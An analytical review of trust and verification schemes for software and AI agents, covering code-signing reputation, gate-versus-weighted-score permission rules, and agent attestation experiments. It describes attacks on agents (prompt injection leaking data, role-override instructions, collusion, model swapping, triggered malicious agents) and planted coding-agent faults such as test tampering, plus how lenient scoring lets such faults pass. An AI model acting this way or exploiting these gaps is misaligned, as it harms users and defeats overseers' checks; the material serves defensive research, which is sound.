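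The EV exemption had ended by then, whichever date is right. According to Microsoft's guide, programs signed through Artifact Signing build a reputation over time like any others, but these certificates were valid for only 72 hours, which left little time to build a record. If the signature did help the malware avoid warnings, the trust probably came from something longer-lived, such as the publisher's identity or the authority that issued the certificate.

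Some evidence suggests that it came from the issuing authority. In *Azure Trusted Signing new intermediate CAs*, a developer complained that every program signed under the service's new issuing authorities triggered a warning, while programs signed under the older ones never had. Jeffery dates this switch to about 26 March 2026. A certificate Fox Tempest supplied to customers in February came from one of the older authorities the developer listed. Microsoft may therefore have been crediting new signatures with their issuer's record, much as the EV exemption did. The evidence is thin, though, because the developer may also have had a good record of their own.

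Attackers also still steal certificates. Antipov (2026), in *75 украденных подписей DigiCert и троян 2008 года*, reports that hackers got into the systems of DigiCert, a large certificate authority, through a support request and stole 75 signatures.

### Did the exemption help more than it harmed?

With the exemption, an honest new company could avoid weeks of warnings for perhaps a few hundred dollars extra. The earlier SmartScreen guide puts a standard certificate at $150 to $300 a year and an EV certificate at $400 or more. ComodoSSLstore, which sells certificates, told developers they could "skip to the front of the line".

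The benefit depended on money and legal status. EV certificates were not generally available to individuals, so hobbyists still had to wait to build a reputation. Critics said from the start that SmartScreen pushed developers into buying certificates. Microsoft replied in 2012 that nobody needed an EV certificate to build a reputation, which was true but did not shorten the wait for developers who couldn't get one.

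In 2017, attackers paid far more, at least $2,000 above the price of a standard certificate. That price could deter someone planning a single small fraud, but a $2,500 certificate that gets malware onto 1,000 computers before anyone notices costs only $2.50 per computer. As with false ratings in ERC-8004, the price did not rise with the harm an attacker could do.

The threat of losing the certificate's reputation also meant little to someone using a stolen identity for a few days.

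Whether the exemption did more good than harm depends on how many legitimate programs it spared a warning and how much malware it let through. Neither Microsoft's documents nor *Issued for Abuse* gives those numbers. A wrong warning does less harm than wrongly refusing an honest newcomer in the constructed example, because a user can still run the program unless an employer has disabled that option.

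### Newcomers without the exemption

Developers were slow to learn that the rule had changed. On 30 July 2024, Kim asked on Microsoft's support site whether EV certificates would now have to build a reputation too (*Program Requirements*, 2024). In January 2026, the open-source project Betterbird (2026) told its users that its harmless new releases set off warnings. It had bought a standard certificate at an open-source discount and still believed that a more expensive EV certificate would be trusted immediately. DigiCert now tells its customers that files signed with either kind of certificate must build a reputation.

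The wait can be much longer than several weeks. In the developer forum thread *Microsoft SmartScreen and OV Certificates*, one participant still got warnings more than seven weeks after releasing programs with a new standard certificate. Another replied that such a certificate was "the new unsigned app, but expensive". According to a later post, the warnings stopped after seven months. These individual reports show that long waits happen, but not how common they are, because developers without problems have less reason to post.

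A newcomer without a record can still avoid the wait by publishing through the Microsoft Store, where Microsoft signs the program with its own certificate and SmartScreen shows no warning. This route depends on more than the publisher's identity. When the store opened in 2012, Microsoft required a review of each application as well as a check on its developer.

Outside the store, Microsoft recommends Artifact Signing, which costs about $10 a month, but a signed program still has to build up a record. Jeffery suggests releasing to a small audience first. Lawrence points to small installers that download the rest of the program. These installers rarely need to change, so they can keep their record while developers update the program itself.

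Microsoft's advice on speeding up the process is inconsistent. The current guide says developers have no way to submit a file for a reputation review on consumers' computers. In a post updated in September 2026, Lawrence tells developers to submit files signed with a new certificate so that Microsoft's systems recognize the certificate before release. A forum user in *Microsoft SmartScreen and OV Certificates* reports similar advice from Microsoft's support staff. Submitting a file may therefore help, but a developer can't count on it to prevent the first warnings.

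On some Windows 11 computers, a newer feature called Smart App Control may replace SmartScreen. It checks every program component for a valid signature and considers reputation only if it finds none, so an ordinary certificate can again substitute for a record. Windows blocks any component that has neither a valid signature nor a good reputation, including new unsigned programs that SmartScreen would only have warned about.

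## Runtime Assurance Contracts: a weighted sum tested against a conjunction

SmartScreen's old exemption and Cloudflare's example rule both accept one good signal in place of another. Serhii Zabolotnii wants to rule this out for agents whose mistakes have serious consequences. *Trust Is Not a Score*, which Zabolotnii published in October 2026 and later corrected, proposes a Runtime Assurance Contract, a set of rules that fixes in advance what an agent may do on its own and which checks must succeed before it acts. The paper also tests a conjunction and a weighted sum on the same inputs, so any difference in the results comes from the rule used to combine them.

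### Gates and soft scores

Under a contract, each mandatory gate returns pass, fail or unknown, and an action goes ahead only if every gate returns pass. If any gate returns fail or unknown, the system must instead retry, switch to another component, ask a person, wait or stop.

Soft scores, such as an agent's average performance, may influence which agent gets a task but can never authorize an action. Suppose a coding agent has completed 99 per cent of its past tasks, but the scan of its latest change for leaked passwords did not finish. The contract allows the success rate to count when assigning the task, but not when deciding whether to let the change through.

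With gates g₁ to gₙ, the permission rule is

allow only if g₁ = pass ∧ g₂ = pass ∧ … ∧ gₙ = pass.

The weighted rule in the comparison adds up risk signals. Let mᵢ be 1 if detector i has found a problem and 0 if it hasn't, wᵢ the detector's weight, and τ the threshold. Then

refuse if w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ ≥ τ.

This rule adds up bad signals, unlike the weighted rule in the payment example, so raising the threshold makes it more lenient. If one detector raises an alarm and the others find nothing, the sum may stay below the threshold.

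The permission rule is older than Zabolotnii's paper. *Right-to-Act* (April 2026) already allowed an AI system's action only if every required condition held, and it too divided refusals into deferring, escalating and asking for more information. Besanson (2026), in *One Gate Is Not Enough*, traces the idea back further, to an access control standard called XACML that lets one denial override any number of permissions. Zabolotnii adds a test of how a weighted sum compares with this rule.

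### The test on coding agents

In the test, a coding agent proposes changes to a software project. One detector fires if a change touches files the agent may not edit, another if it exposes a secret such as a password, and a third if it tampers with the software's tests. Zabolotnii built 174 cases, 87 with a planted fault and 87 controls without one. Of the faulty changes, 63 should be blocked and 24 should go to a person for review.

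The weights are 0.45 for the boundary detector, 0.30 for secrets and 0.25 for tests, with a threshold of 0.6. They come from a vendor's published example. With these settings, the weighted rule admits 56 of the 63 changes it should block and all 24 that need a reviewer, which together make up 92 per cent of the faulty changes.

The arithmetic explains why:

| Detectors that fire | Total | Gates | Weighted rule, threshold 0.6 | Weighted rule, threshold 0.25 |
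|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Tests | 0.25 | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| Secrets | 0.30 | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| Boundary | 0.45 | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| Secrets and tests | 0.55 | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| Boundary and tests | 0.70 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Boundary and secrets | 0.75 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| All three | 1.00 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

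At 0.6, no single detector can stop a change. A change that exposes a secret and disables the tests still gets through. The seven changes that the weighted rule refused must have set off the boundary detector and at least one other.

Zabolotnii then tuned the weighted rule in hindsight and found settings under which it makes the same decision as the gates on all 174 cases, including two harmless controls that both methods wrongly refuse. The 56 out of 63 is therefore a result about one vendor's example settings and little evidence about weighted sums in general.

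In the paper's first version, Zabolotnii tried the three weights in all six orders with 19 thresholds. Of these 114 combinations, 30 reproduced the gates' decisions. Every order worked, but only at the five thresholds up to 0.25, the smallest weight. Zabolotnii warns that the share of successful combinations depends on the grid of settings tested and is not an estimate of how often real scoring policies fail.

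The first version used 140 faults and 140 controls, but each of the seven fault classes consisted of 20 variants made from a few templates, so the counts overstated the independent evidence. The corrected version replaced these with 174 cases that each use a distinct mechanism. The main result barely changed, since the example settings had already admitted 120 of the 140 original faults. The two false refusals are new; in the first version, the controls were clean by construction and no rule refused any of them.

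Zabolotnii also included a simpler rule that checks only what the agent declares it is about to do. In the first version, this rule admitted 96 of the 140 faults. It stopped a change when the declaration broke a rule, but it missed every hidden secret because it did not open the files.

### When the two rules agree

The boundary at the smallest weight follows from a short proposition. It assumes three things:

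- All weights and the threshold are greater than zero.
- Each signal is either 0 or 1, and the gates refuse exactly when at least one signal is 1.
- For every signal, the set contains a case in which that signal fires alone.

Under these assumptions, the weighted rule and the gates agree in every case if and only if the threshold is no greater than the smallest weight.

The proof starts with a case in which nothing fires. The total is then 0, which is below any positive threshold, so both rules allow the action whatever the weights are.

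Suppose the threshold is no greater than the smallest weight, and at least one signal fires. The total is at least that signal's weight, because the other terms can't be negative. That weight is at least the smallest weight, so the total reaches the threshold and both rules refuse. The two rules agree in every case.

Suppose instead that the threshold is greater than the smallest weight. By the third assumption, some case sets off only the signal with that weight. The total in that case is below the threshold, so the weighted rule allows an action that the gates block. The two rules therefore disagree, which completes the proof.

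With the example weights, a threshold of 0.25 matches the gates in every row of the table. At 0.26, the rules differ in one row, where the agent has only tampered with the tests. At 0.31, the sum also allows a leaked secret. As Zabolotnii points out, the sum matches the gates only when a single alarm is enough to refuse, so the weights no longer affect the decision.

The third assumption matters to anyone who tunes a threshold on past cases. Suppose every agent in the log that tampered with tests had also crossed a boundary. The lowest total among the faulty cases would then be 0.30, and a threshold of 0.30 would agree with the gates on every case in the log. The first agent whose only fault was tampering with tests would score 0.25 and be accepted.

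The match also depends on the signals being binary. Suppose instead that each detector gives a value between 0 and 1, and its gate refuses a change at 0.5 or above. To refuse every change that trips the tests gate, the weighted rule needs a threshold no higher than 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. But a boundary signal of 0.3, which trips no gate, adds 0.135 and causes a refusal. No threshold reproduces the gates in this setting, so a designer has to choose between missing some faults and refusing some changes that trip no gate.

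### Sums that add good signals

Most trust scores add good signals, and Besanson proves the corresponding condition for them. Let each signal run from 0 to 1, with 0 for a failed gate. If one gate fails, the action can still earn all the other weights. The most it can earn is the total of all weights minus the smallest one. The sum therefore never admits an action with a failed gate if, and only if,

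T > total of all weights − smallest weight.

With the example weights, T must be above 0.75. For two signals, the threshold must exceed both weights, as in the first section. The condition also mirrors Zabolotnii's, because refusing at 0.25 risk points is the same as requiring more than 0.75 good points. By the same conversion, the vendor's threshold of 0.6 was very lenient, since a change needed only a little over 0.4 good points out of 1.

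Besanson had first made the stronger claim that every rule of this kind could admit an action with a failed gate. A reviewer refuted this with three signals of weight 1 and a threshold of 2.5, where an action with a failed gate scores at most 2 and is rejected. Zabolotnii's first run had pointed towards the same mistake. It used only the vendor's settings, and its results suggested that the weighted sum was worse under any settings. A later search over other thresholds showed that it was not.

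The condition protects only against signals of exactly 0. In Besanson's system, a gate can give five responses: admit (1), substitute a corrected value (0.75), scale the action down (0.5), escalate to a person (0.25), and block (0). An escalation means that the action must not run until somebody has reviewed it, but it still adds a quarter of the gate's weight to the total. With weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.8, a block by any gate stops the action. But if the third gate escalates and the others admit, the total is 0.45 + 0.30 + 0.0625 = 0.8125, and the action runs without review. Besanson found this problem while checking the condition, when 25 of 800 random tests contradicted it, all because of escalations.

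Besanson also counted how often such sums overrule a gate. Three gates with five responses each produce 125 combinations, and in 98 of them at least one gate escalates or blocks. Across 264 settings of the weights and thresholds, the worst setting admitted 48 of those 98 combinations.

That maximum exaggerates the problem, because a rule can reach it while ignoring two of the three gates. With all the weight on one gate and a threshold of 0.5, the sum admits 48. But more sensible weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 don't do much better, and admit 38 of the 98 with the same scoring and threshold.

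These are counts of possible combinations, and real agents may rarely produce the worst ones. *AgentAudit* offers a little evidence from actual evaluations of agents. Several of its published totals are exactly 30, the cap it applies when a critical score is very low. A plain weighted average would have given a different number in those cases.

### When a check returns no result

Suppose the detector for secrets crashes. Under a Runtime Assurance Contract its gate is unknown, so the change can't go ahead.

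The weighted rule again depends on how a programmer fills in the missing result. A default of 0 counts against the agent in a sum of good signals, but in a sum of risks it means the detector found no problem. A change with a leaked password then scores 0 and passes at any positive threshold, even one that matched the gates on every test case.

A designer could record every missing result as 1 in a risk sum. This makes the sum match the gates again, because a missing result then causes a refusal just as an alarm does. But it also hides whether the scan found a password or only crashed and needs another run.

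*VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a proposed control system for companies' agents, handles unknowns in a fixed order:

1. If any rule that applies to the action denies it, the system denies it.
2. Otherwise a person reviews the action if a rule asks for a review, if required evidence is missing, or if no rule covers the action.
3. The system allows whatever is left.

A permission can't override a denial, and an action nobody anticipated goes to a person. The contract allows more responses to an unknown, such as a retry, but neither design automatically lets an action through on an unknown.

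Sending unknowns to human reviewers works only if reviewers are available. Zabolotnii makes review capacity part of the contract, so an action that needs a reviewer waits until one is free. He acknowledges that waiting can itself cause harm, such as delayed medical care or a stopped service. The two false refusals in the test don't measure these harms, because nobody was waiting for the simulated changes.

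### Faults that no detector saw

Zabolotnii had both chosen the gates and planted the faults in the earlier tests. For a second set of 124 cases, a model from a different vendor wrote the cases blind. The gates and the tuned weighted rule each admitted 35 of the 79 faulty cases, or 44 per cent. After the labels were adjudicated, each admitted 16 of 62 faulty cases, or 26 per cent.

The rules failed together because no detector fired, and in Zabolotnii's words, "a missing detector is invisible to every decision rule". If every signal is 0, every gate passes and every weighted sum is 0. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, since a threshold of 0 would also block all harmless changes.

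Blocking unknown results also doesn't catch faults that nobody built a detector for. A gate can return unknown only if it exists and fails to produce a result. When a kind of fault has no gate, there is no unknown result to block, and the remaining gates all pass.

This is probably the paper's most important number for choosing between rules. On the first set, the weighted rule caught nearly all the faults or almost none, depending on the threshold. On the blind set, even the strict rule missed between a quarter and almost half of the faults, and catching those would have required more or better detectors.

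Besanson reaches the same conclusion from a simulation of an agent that reorders stock for a shop. The three gates check whether the agent has the authority to place an order, whether the budget covers it, and whether the data behind it are valid. Besanson planted two kinds of wrong but plausible prices, which none of the gates was designed to find. The three gates together found none of them in any of the 30 runs. Combined checks catch only the faults that at least one of them can detect.

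An undetected error can also do damage later. When Besanson's data gate finds an invalid price, it substitutes the last price it accepted for that product. If that earlier price was one of the plausible errors, the gate replaces the invalid price with a wrong one that passed its checks. In the version of the simulation with daily orders, this happened 14.7 times per run on average. Requiring three consistent prices in a row before trusting one reduced the average to 0.2.

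Reputation systems have a similar weakness. If nobody notices that the translation agent copied the shipping records, the job enters its history as a success, and the improved rating helps it get the next one. Waiting for several good jobs would help less than it did in Besanson's simulation, because the errors there were random, whereas a dishonest agent can cheat in the same undetected way three times in a row.

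### Approvals that no longer apply

A gate's answer applies to one version of an action and may no longer hold if the action changes afterwards. In one example from Besanson's simulation, the data gate corrects the price on an order, which raises the order's value from 31.06 to 40.02, above the agent's limit of 35.54. If every gate checks only the original order, all of them accept it, and the corrected order breaks the limit. In a run of 10,164 decisions that Besanson set up to provoke this problem, a single round of checks let 239 such orders through. Running all the gates again on the corrected order stopped them.

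Zabolotnii's contract ties each verification and each approval to the version it covers. The paper tests the contract on 18 short histories in which a change is verified, perhaps approved, and sometimes altered before it runs. The full contract makes the expected decision in all 18. A plain conjunction, which checks only the current state of the gates, gets 12 right. A version that accepts old approvals after a change gets 13, and one that treats a reviewer as always available gets 16.

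Zabolotnii wrote both the histories and the expected decisions, so the 18 out of 18 shows only that the program follows its own specification. The 12 is more informative because it shows that "every gate must pass" is an incomplete rule until the designer also says how long a pass remains valid.

The contract has no measured advantage over a conventional system with the same features. In a further test, agents tried to merge changes into a protected part of a software project. Zabolotnii compared the contract with a separately written conventional program that followed the same policy and also remembered approvals, expiry times and reviewers' availability. An AI model wrote 24 episodes containing 72 attempted actions, and two sessions of another model labelled each attempt without seeing the output of either system. The two sessions agreed on every label, marking 30 attempts to allow, 30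 to review and 12 to block. The contract and the conventional program both matched all 72 labels.

The tie means that whatever protection the contract gives comes from its policy, which any competent program can follow. The tie is only weak evidence that the policy is right, because the labelling sessions received the policy as their instructions and used the same model, so they could easily share a mistake. None of the attempts reached the point where an action had to wait because no reviewer was available, so that part of the contract was not tested.

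Zabolotnii published the code and data for the merging test, so outsiders can rerun it. The code for the original gates and the program that generated the faults remain private, so readers can't check that the detectors work as described, though they can recount the logged decisions. Under Zabolotnii's direction, an AI coding assistant wrote much of the original test, including the faults that need review.

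Zabolotnii acknowledges most of this and describes the work as a study of mechanisms that doesn't establish safety in use. All the tests concern software, and they don't show whether the contract would improve decisions in a real system with noisy detectors and busy reviewers. Zabolotnii thinks a convincing study would use real tasks with serious consequences, have two qualified people label them in advance, and compare the contract with a rival that has the same detectors.

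### Applying the result to ratings and attestations

The three signals in the main test are risk detectors that examine one proposed change. None measures an agent's past behavior, so the test provides no evidence about how well ratings work. The proposition still applies because it concerns only the arithmetic. A rating below the pass mark and a missing attestation can replace two alarms.

The gates wrongly refused 2 of 87 controls, about 2 per cent, but the rate would be higher in the payment example. There, 20 per cent of honest agents failed the reputation test, and a contract that made that test a gate would refuse all of them.

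*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a score that mixes verification with reputation to rate skills, which are add-on packages that give an agent new abilities. Two of its four signals are verification evidence: who signed the skill, and what an analysis of its code found. The other two resemble reputation: how widely people use the skill and how they review it, and whether it has a record of security incidents. The total places the skill in one of four trust levels, with boundaries at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, and a company can require a minimum level before anyone installs a skill.

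Applying Besanson's reasoning to one signal at a time shows which signals can block a skill. The totals below are for a recently updated skill that doesn't depend on other skills.

| Signal | Weight | Highest total if the signal is 0 | A gate at 0.50? | A gate at 0.75? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | 0.3 | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Code analysis | 0.3 | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Community | 0.2 | 0.8 | No | No |
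| History | 0.2 | 0.8 | No | No |

At the highest level, both kinds of verification act as gates and neither kind of reputation does. A skill with a string of past incidents can still reach 0.8, although the paper describes this level as requiring a clean record. One level down, there are no gates. A skill can reach 0.7 through its signature and popularity even if the analysis found critical violations, although the paper describes skills at that level as having passed a basic analysis.

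A separate check in this design excludes any skill that needs more access than the company's policy allows, whatever its score. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) extends this to a general rule, which permits a weighted risk score only after every hard condition has been checked.

In a Runtime Assurance Contract, the purchasing agent's rating of translators would work best as a soft score. If it were a gate, it would return "unknown" for every newcomer and block them all. A soft score could instead determine which translator the firm asks first, so a newcomer with a valid attestation would start at the back of the queue but could still get work.

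## Agent Trust Infrastructure: every cryptographic check must pass

A Runtime Assurance Contract requires each action that an agent proposes inside one system to pass every gate. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) applies the same rule to requests that one organisation's agent sends to another's. Nguyen and Husain switched the checks on one at a time and measured how many attacks the system stopped at each stage.

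ATI uses no reputation score. One of its five components is called the "trust plane", but it only establishes whether a recognised authority issued an agent's certificate. It does not consider the agent's past behaviour.

### One request between two universities

The test system simulates a federation of eight organisations that resemble universities, with agents for admissions, financial aid, student records, advising and outside contacts. Suppose an agent at one university asks another for a student's record. The two have already exchanged the public keys of their certificate authorities, and each authority issues certificates only to its own agents. In the full design, the request then has to pass four checks:

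1. **Identity.** The agent signs the request with its private key. Its identifier is a hash of its public key, so it can't choose the identifier freely. The check compares the signature with the key and the key with the identifier.
2. **Certificate.** The certificate must name that identifier, come from an authority in the federation and still be valid. The authority must belong to the organisation that the certificate names, and the receiving university must not have revoked the agent or its organisation.
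3. **Attestation.** The check compares the model, the code of a chosen tool and a hash of the system prompt with the approved versions. The system prompt is the standing text that tells an agent what its role is.
4. **Policy.** At every database read or write, three fixed rules apply. A request from another organisation may read but not write, nobody may process the same transaction twice, and the financial aid office refuses any read that would return more than one record.

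The first three checks run before the language model does:

signature valid ∧ certificate valid ∧ configuration approved → the agent runs

Each database call must then also pass the policy check. All four components run in ordinary code outside the model, so a persuasive message can't get them to reverse a refusal. The fifth component records allowed actions but doesn't block any. Its log is signed, and every entry includes a hash of the one before.

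In one demonstration, an organisation's agent told another organisation to mark a student as having graduated. The sender was genuine, so the request passed the first three checks. The policy check blocked it when the receiving agent tried to write to the database. Without ATI, the same request changed the record.

The simulation simplifies this sequence. It checks the sender's key and certificate once, where a request enters the federation, and there it attests the receiving agent rather than the sender. This protects a university against someone tampering with its agent, but the same check would give the purchasing agent no information about the translator's software.

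Nguyen and Husain's downloadable package does check the sender. The sender's certificate authority can write the approved model, tools and prompt hash into the agent's identity token. Each request must then carry a signed report of what the agent is running, which the receiver compares with the token. The receiver needs this comparison more than the one in the simulation, but all the published results come from the simulation. The sender's own computer produces the report, so an attacker who controls that computer can report the approved configuration regardless of what is running. Nguyen and Husain suggest hardware-backed attestation as a remedy but have not built it.

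### What each check added

The experiment covered 14 attacks, each tried in five wordings on five language models, three times per combination, for 75 trials per attack. Five judge models read each transcript and voted on whether the system had stopped the attack. The attack trials used only two of the eight organisations and two of the six agent frameworks in the simulation.

The table gives the percentage of trials in which the system stopped the attack. Each column keeps the checks from the columns before it.

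| Attack | No checks | + Identity | + Certificate | + Attestation | + Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without credentials | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Forged or stolen certificate | 53 | 56 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Compromised partner organisation | 37 | 37 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Swapped model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Tampered tool | 79 | 77 | 81 | 100 | 100 |
| Repeated transaction | 15 | 13 | 17 | 15 | 75 |
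| Unauthorised write to another organisation | 15 | 19 | 13 | 16 | 71 |
| Agent told to ignore its role | 44 | 61 | 68 | 69 | 67 |
| Insider's bulk export | 96 | 87 | 84 | 77 | 81 |
| Hostile instructions in data | 51 | 53 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Collusion | 31 | 21 | 23 | 29 | 32 |
| **Average of these 11** | 40 | 48 | 57 | 69 | 80 |
| Expired certificate | 54 | | 100 | | |
| Certificate for somebody else's organisation | 75 | | 100 | | |
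| Altered system prompt | 27 | | | 100 | |

Nguyen and Husain did not run the trials for the blank cells. In their table, they infer the results from how the checks work. Including these values raises the average over all 14 attacks from 43 to 84 per cent.

In the payment example, both tests caught some of the same malicious agents, and their pass rates multiplied. The checks in ATI hardly overlap. If an agent's model is swapped, its key and certificate stay the same, so it passes the identity and certificate checks every time and only attestation stops it.

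The figures in the first column depend on how often each model itself refuses a request that looks harmful. One model resisted hostile instructions in 93 per cent of trials, while two others never did. Testing only the first model would have made the system look much safer.

Two of the largest gains depend on how the trials were set up. The substitute model did its job normally, but the trial counted as a successful attack because the model was unapproved. The rise from 0 to 100 per cent therefore shows that the check detects a changed configuration, whether or not the change did any harm. The compromised partner fails the certificate check because the receiving organisation has already revoked it. The trials don't measure how long it would take to discover the compromise.

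The average also depends on which attacks the researchers include. Including the last three in the table, which the checks always stop, raises the final figure from 80 to 84 per cent. If those three had got through as often as hostile instructions do, the final figure would have been 74 per cent. Neither figure is an estimate of the share of real attacks that ATI would stop.

Small differences in the table mean little, because results for attacks that no check targets moved by 10 to 25 points between columns, which Nguyen and Husain treat as noise. Calls to three of the models had failed, so the judges may have received empty replies in some early trials. Four of the five judges were also among the models under test, although the panel agreed on 96 per cent of its votes. These problems are unlikely to explain a jump from 0 to 100 per cent, but they could hide a modest benefit or harm.

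### What still gets through

With every check on, the 11 comparable attacks still succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. Collusion, hostile instructions and agents told to ignore their role accounted for two thirds of these successful attacks.

In the collusion attack, one request reads private data from two offices and combines them into a profile. Honest work that involves two offices looks identical, so a rule that blocked the attack would block that work too. ATI lets the request through and flags it in the log for a person to review. It also flags one of the six harmless tasks in the test for the same reason.

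Repeated transactions and unauthorised writes make up another quarter of the failures, although the policy check has a rule for each. The rule against repeated transactions relies on a transaction number in the write, which some models leave out. The rule against unauthorised writes applies only when the agent calls the function that writes to the database. Presumably the judges also counted some trials in which an agent only claimed to have made the change.

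A designer could close these gaps by tightening the rules. Hostile instructions are a harder problem, because the agent can do harm even when every check works as intended.

### Valid credentials, harmful conduct

As in the payment example, a prompt injection can make an honest translation agent leak the shipping records. The agent's key, certificate and configuration stay the same, so it still passes all three entry checks.

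In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the British government's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why developers can't simply repair this. A conventional database can keep commands separate from the data it stores, but a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far and has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. David C therefore calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks developers may never be able to eliminate the problem.

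In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) describe a related limit, which is that credentials identifying running software authenticate "the container and not the content". They prove which process is running but don't guarantee what it will do next. Attestation covers part of this gap. As *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out, an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model, and attestation can reveal that. But it can't reveal what an approved model will do with the next document.

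A provider may run a different model from the one that was approved. Many agents call a model on a provider's computers, so the agent's operator can attest only to which model it requested. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found no software method that lets customers reliably detect substitution by a determined provider, and judged attestation from secure hardware the most robust option. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a provider that uses a cheaper model for only a small share of requests. Honest providers also run the same model with different settings, which a simple audit can mistake for substitution.

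David C recommends fixed rules that limit what an agent can do, whatever its model decides. ATI's policy check applies rules of this kind, but it has only three, and none covers an agent that leaks data it was allowed to read.

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system with a wider set of limits. It is designed for agents on shared supercomputers, where an agent inherits all of its user's permissions. AEGIS uses the agent's task to derive a profile of the files, network addresses and tools the agent may use and how much data it may send. It records the agent's calls to the operating system, compares them with the profile every second, and can slow, suspend or end a job that breaks the limits. The resulting evidence is still verification evidence because it concerns what the agent is doing now.

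AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack the researchers staged, in three trials each, after about half a second. By then the agent had typically sent between 50 and 519 bytes, which is little for a research dataset but enough for a password. In a separate test, 42 harmless actions caused no false alarms, a result compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7 per cent.

The behavioural limits alone caught three of the four attacks in a controlled version of the test. Catching the fourth required a list of known hostile phrases, an approach David C warns against because attackers can reword an instruction endlessly. Li, Niu and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS depends on the quality of its profiles. If a translator may send long texts to a customer, its profile will also permit some leaks.

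### What the checks cost

ATI's checks take about 174 microseconds for a request with one database call. A model call often takes a second or more, so the checks add about 0.02 per cent to the time. Signature and certificate checks take 151 microseconds, and writing the log entry takes most of the rest. Attestation takes 0.2 microseconds, excluding the prompt hash, because it only compares values inside one program. It produces no evidence that an outsider could check.

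Evidence that an outsider can verify takes longer to produce. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), attestation with secure hardware took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent. Spread over 1,000 requests, the 25.5-second total adds about 26 milliseconds to each, but later requests then rely on an old report. Checking a finished report takes about 5 milliseconds, once per session, according to *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026).

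Other designs slow the agent while it works. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) reports that running an agent and its safety filter in secure hardware took 25 to 38 per cent longer, plus about 100 milliseconds for each attestation. For agents that call a provider's model, *VET Your Agent* (2025) found that proving where a reply came from typically added 15 to 80 per cent to the time for the first message. A purchasing agent could easily accept such delays before paying a large advance, but perhaps not for every tariff code lookup.

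False refusals may be a bigger drawback than the computing time the checks need. On six kinds of harmless task, agents succeeded in 82 of 90 trials without ATI and 83 of 90 with it. The checks did no visible harm, although 90 trials could miss a real loss of several percentage points. The tasks were ordinary requests in a system with up-to-date records, and Nguyen and Husain did not test an honest agent with a lapsed certificate, or one whose operator had just corrected a comma in its system prompt. That correction changes the hash, so ATI would refuse the agent until somebody approved the new version. In the payment example, each such refusal would cost the firm the $50 it gains from a good translation.

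### Could a conduct record catch the rest?

*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) proposes shared reputation scores to expose agents that pass static checks but fail during execution. This description fits the attacks that get past ATI reasonably well. Nguyen and Husain did not test such a score, so any claim about how it would perform on these attacks rests on analysis.

A record of past behaviour can help only if misconduct recurs and somebody notices it. Misconduct caused by hostile instructions may recur, because some models in the test followed such instructions every time, while one rarely did. ATI's log identifies the model behind each action, so an organisation could learn from past incidents which models to avoid. It could learn the same thing by testing the models beforehand, without anyone being harmed. A record would give no warning the first time somebody hijacks a normally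 reliable agent.

An agent that keeps trying to step outside its role would be easier to catch. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine their methods, so failed calls can reveal an attack early. ATI's log covers allowed actions, but a useful conduct record would also need the refusals. Collusion is the least promising case, because an honest agent that regularly works with two offices collects the same flags as a dishonest one, and the record separates them only after a reviewer has judged the flagged requests.

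Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, tested a conduct record on agents that behave well until a trigger makes them malicious. Their system audits the instructions that agents send one another and keeps a trust score for each agent. If every action has equal weight and we ignore starting values, the score is

T = s / (s + Ψ × u),

where s is the number of safe actions, u the number of unsafe ones, and Ψ a penalty much greater than 1. An agent whose score falls below 0.3 loses its place to a clean copy.

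| | Attacks stopped | Harmless tasks wrongly flagged | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an agent after one failed check | 94.8% | 15.3% | 66.5% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 2.2% | 84.9% |

Using the record greatly reduced false alarms with little loss of security. When the researchers switched the record off and kept the other parts of DynaTrust, the share of attacks the system stopped fell by 5 to 21 percentage points. A history can therefore add to checks on current behaviour, at least inside one system where an auditor sees every message. Organisations that deal with each other rarely have such an auditor.

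Removal was slow, however. In a run of 100 turns with 20 attacks, the malicious agent's score first dropped clearly at turn 7, but the system did not remove the agent until turn 69. Under the formula, past good conduct delays removal. With an illustrative penalty of 10, an agent with 60 safe actions falls below 0.3 at its 15th unsafe action, while an agent with 600 safe actions does so at its 141st. DynaTrust can still block individual instructions in the meantime, but a system that relied on the score alone would let a patient attacker take many unsafe actions. Li, Hu and colleagues also concede that a group of colluding agents could dominate the panel that judges suspicious instructions.

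ATI could partly supply the persistent identity that a reputation system needs, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes. An ATI agent can get a new identifier by generating a new key, but its certificate still names its organisation. A reputation record kept for the organisation would survive the change, though the organisation's careful and careless agents would share it.

ATI's log is less suitable. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls for tamper-evident records across many sessions and a baseline of normal behaviour for each setting. The log reveals changes to its entries, but not the deletion of the most recent ones. It also stores the details of each action only as hashes, which protects students' privacy but means another university could not tell from the log whether an agent had behaved well.

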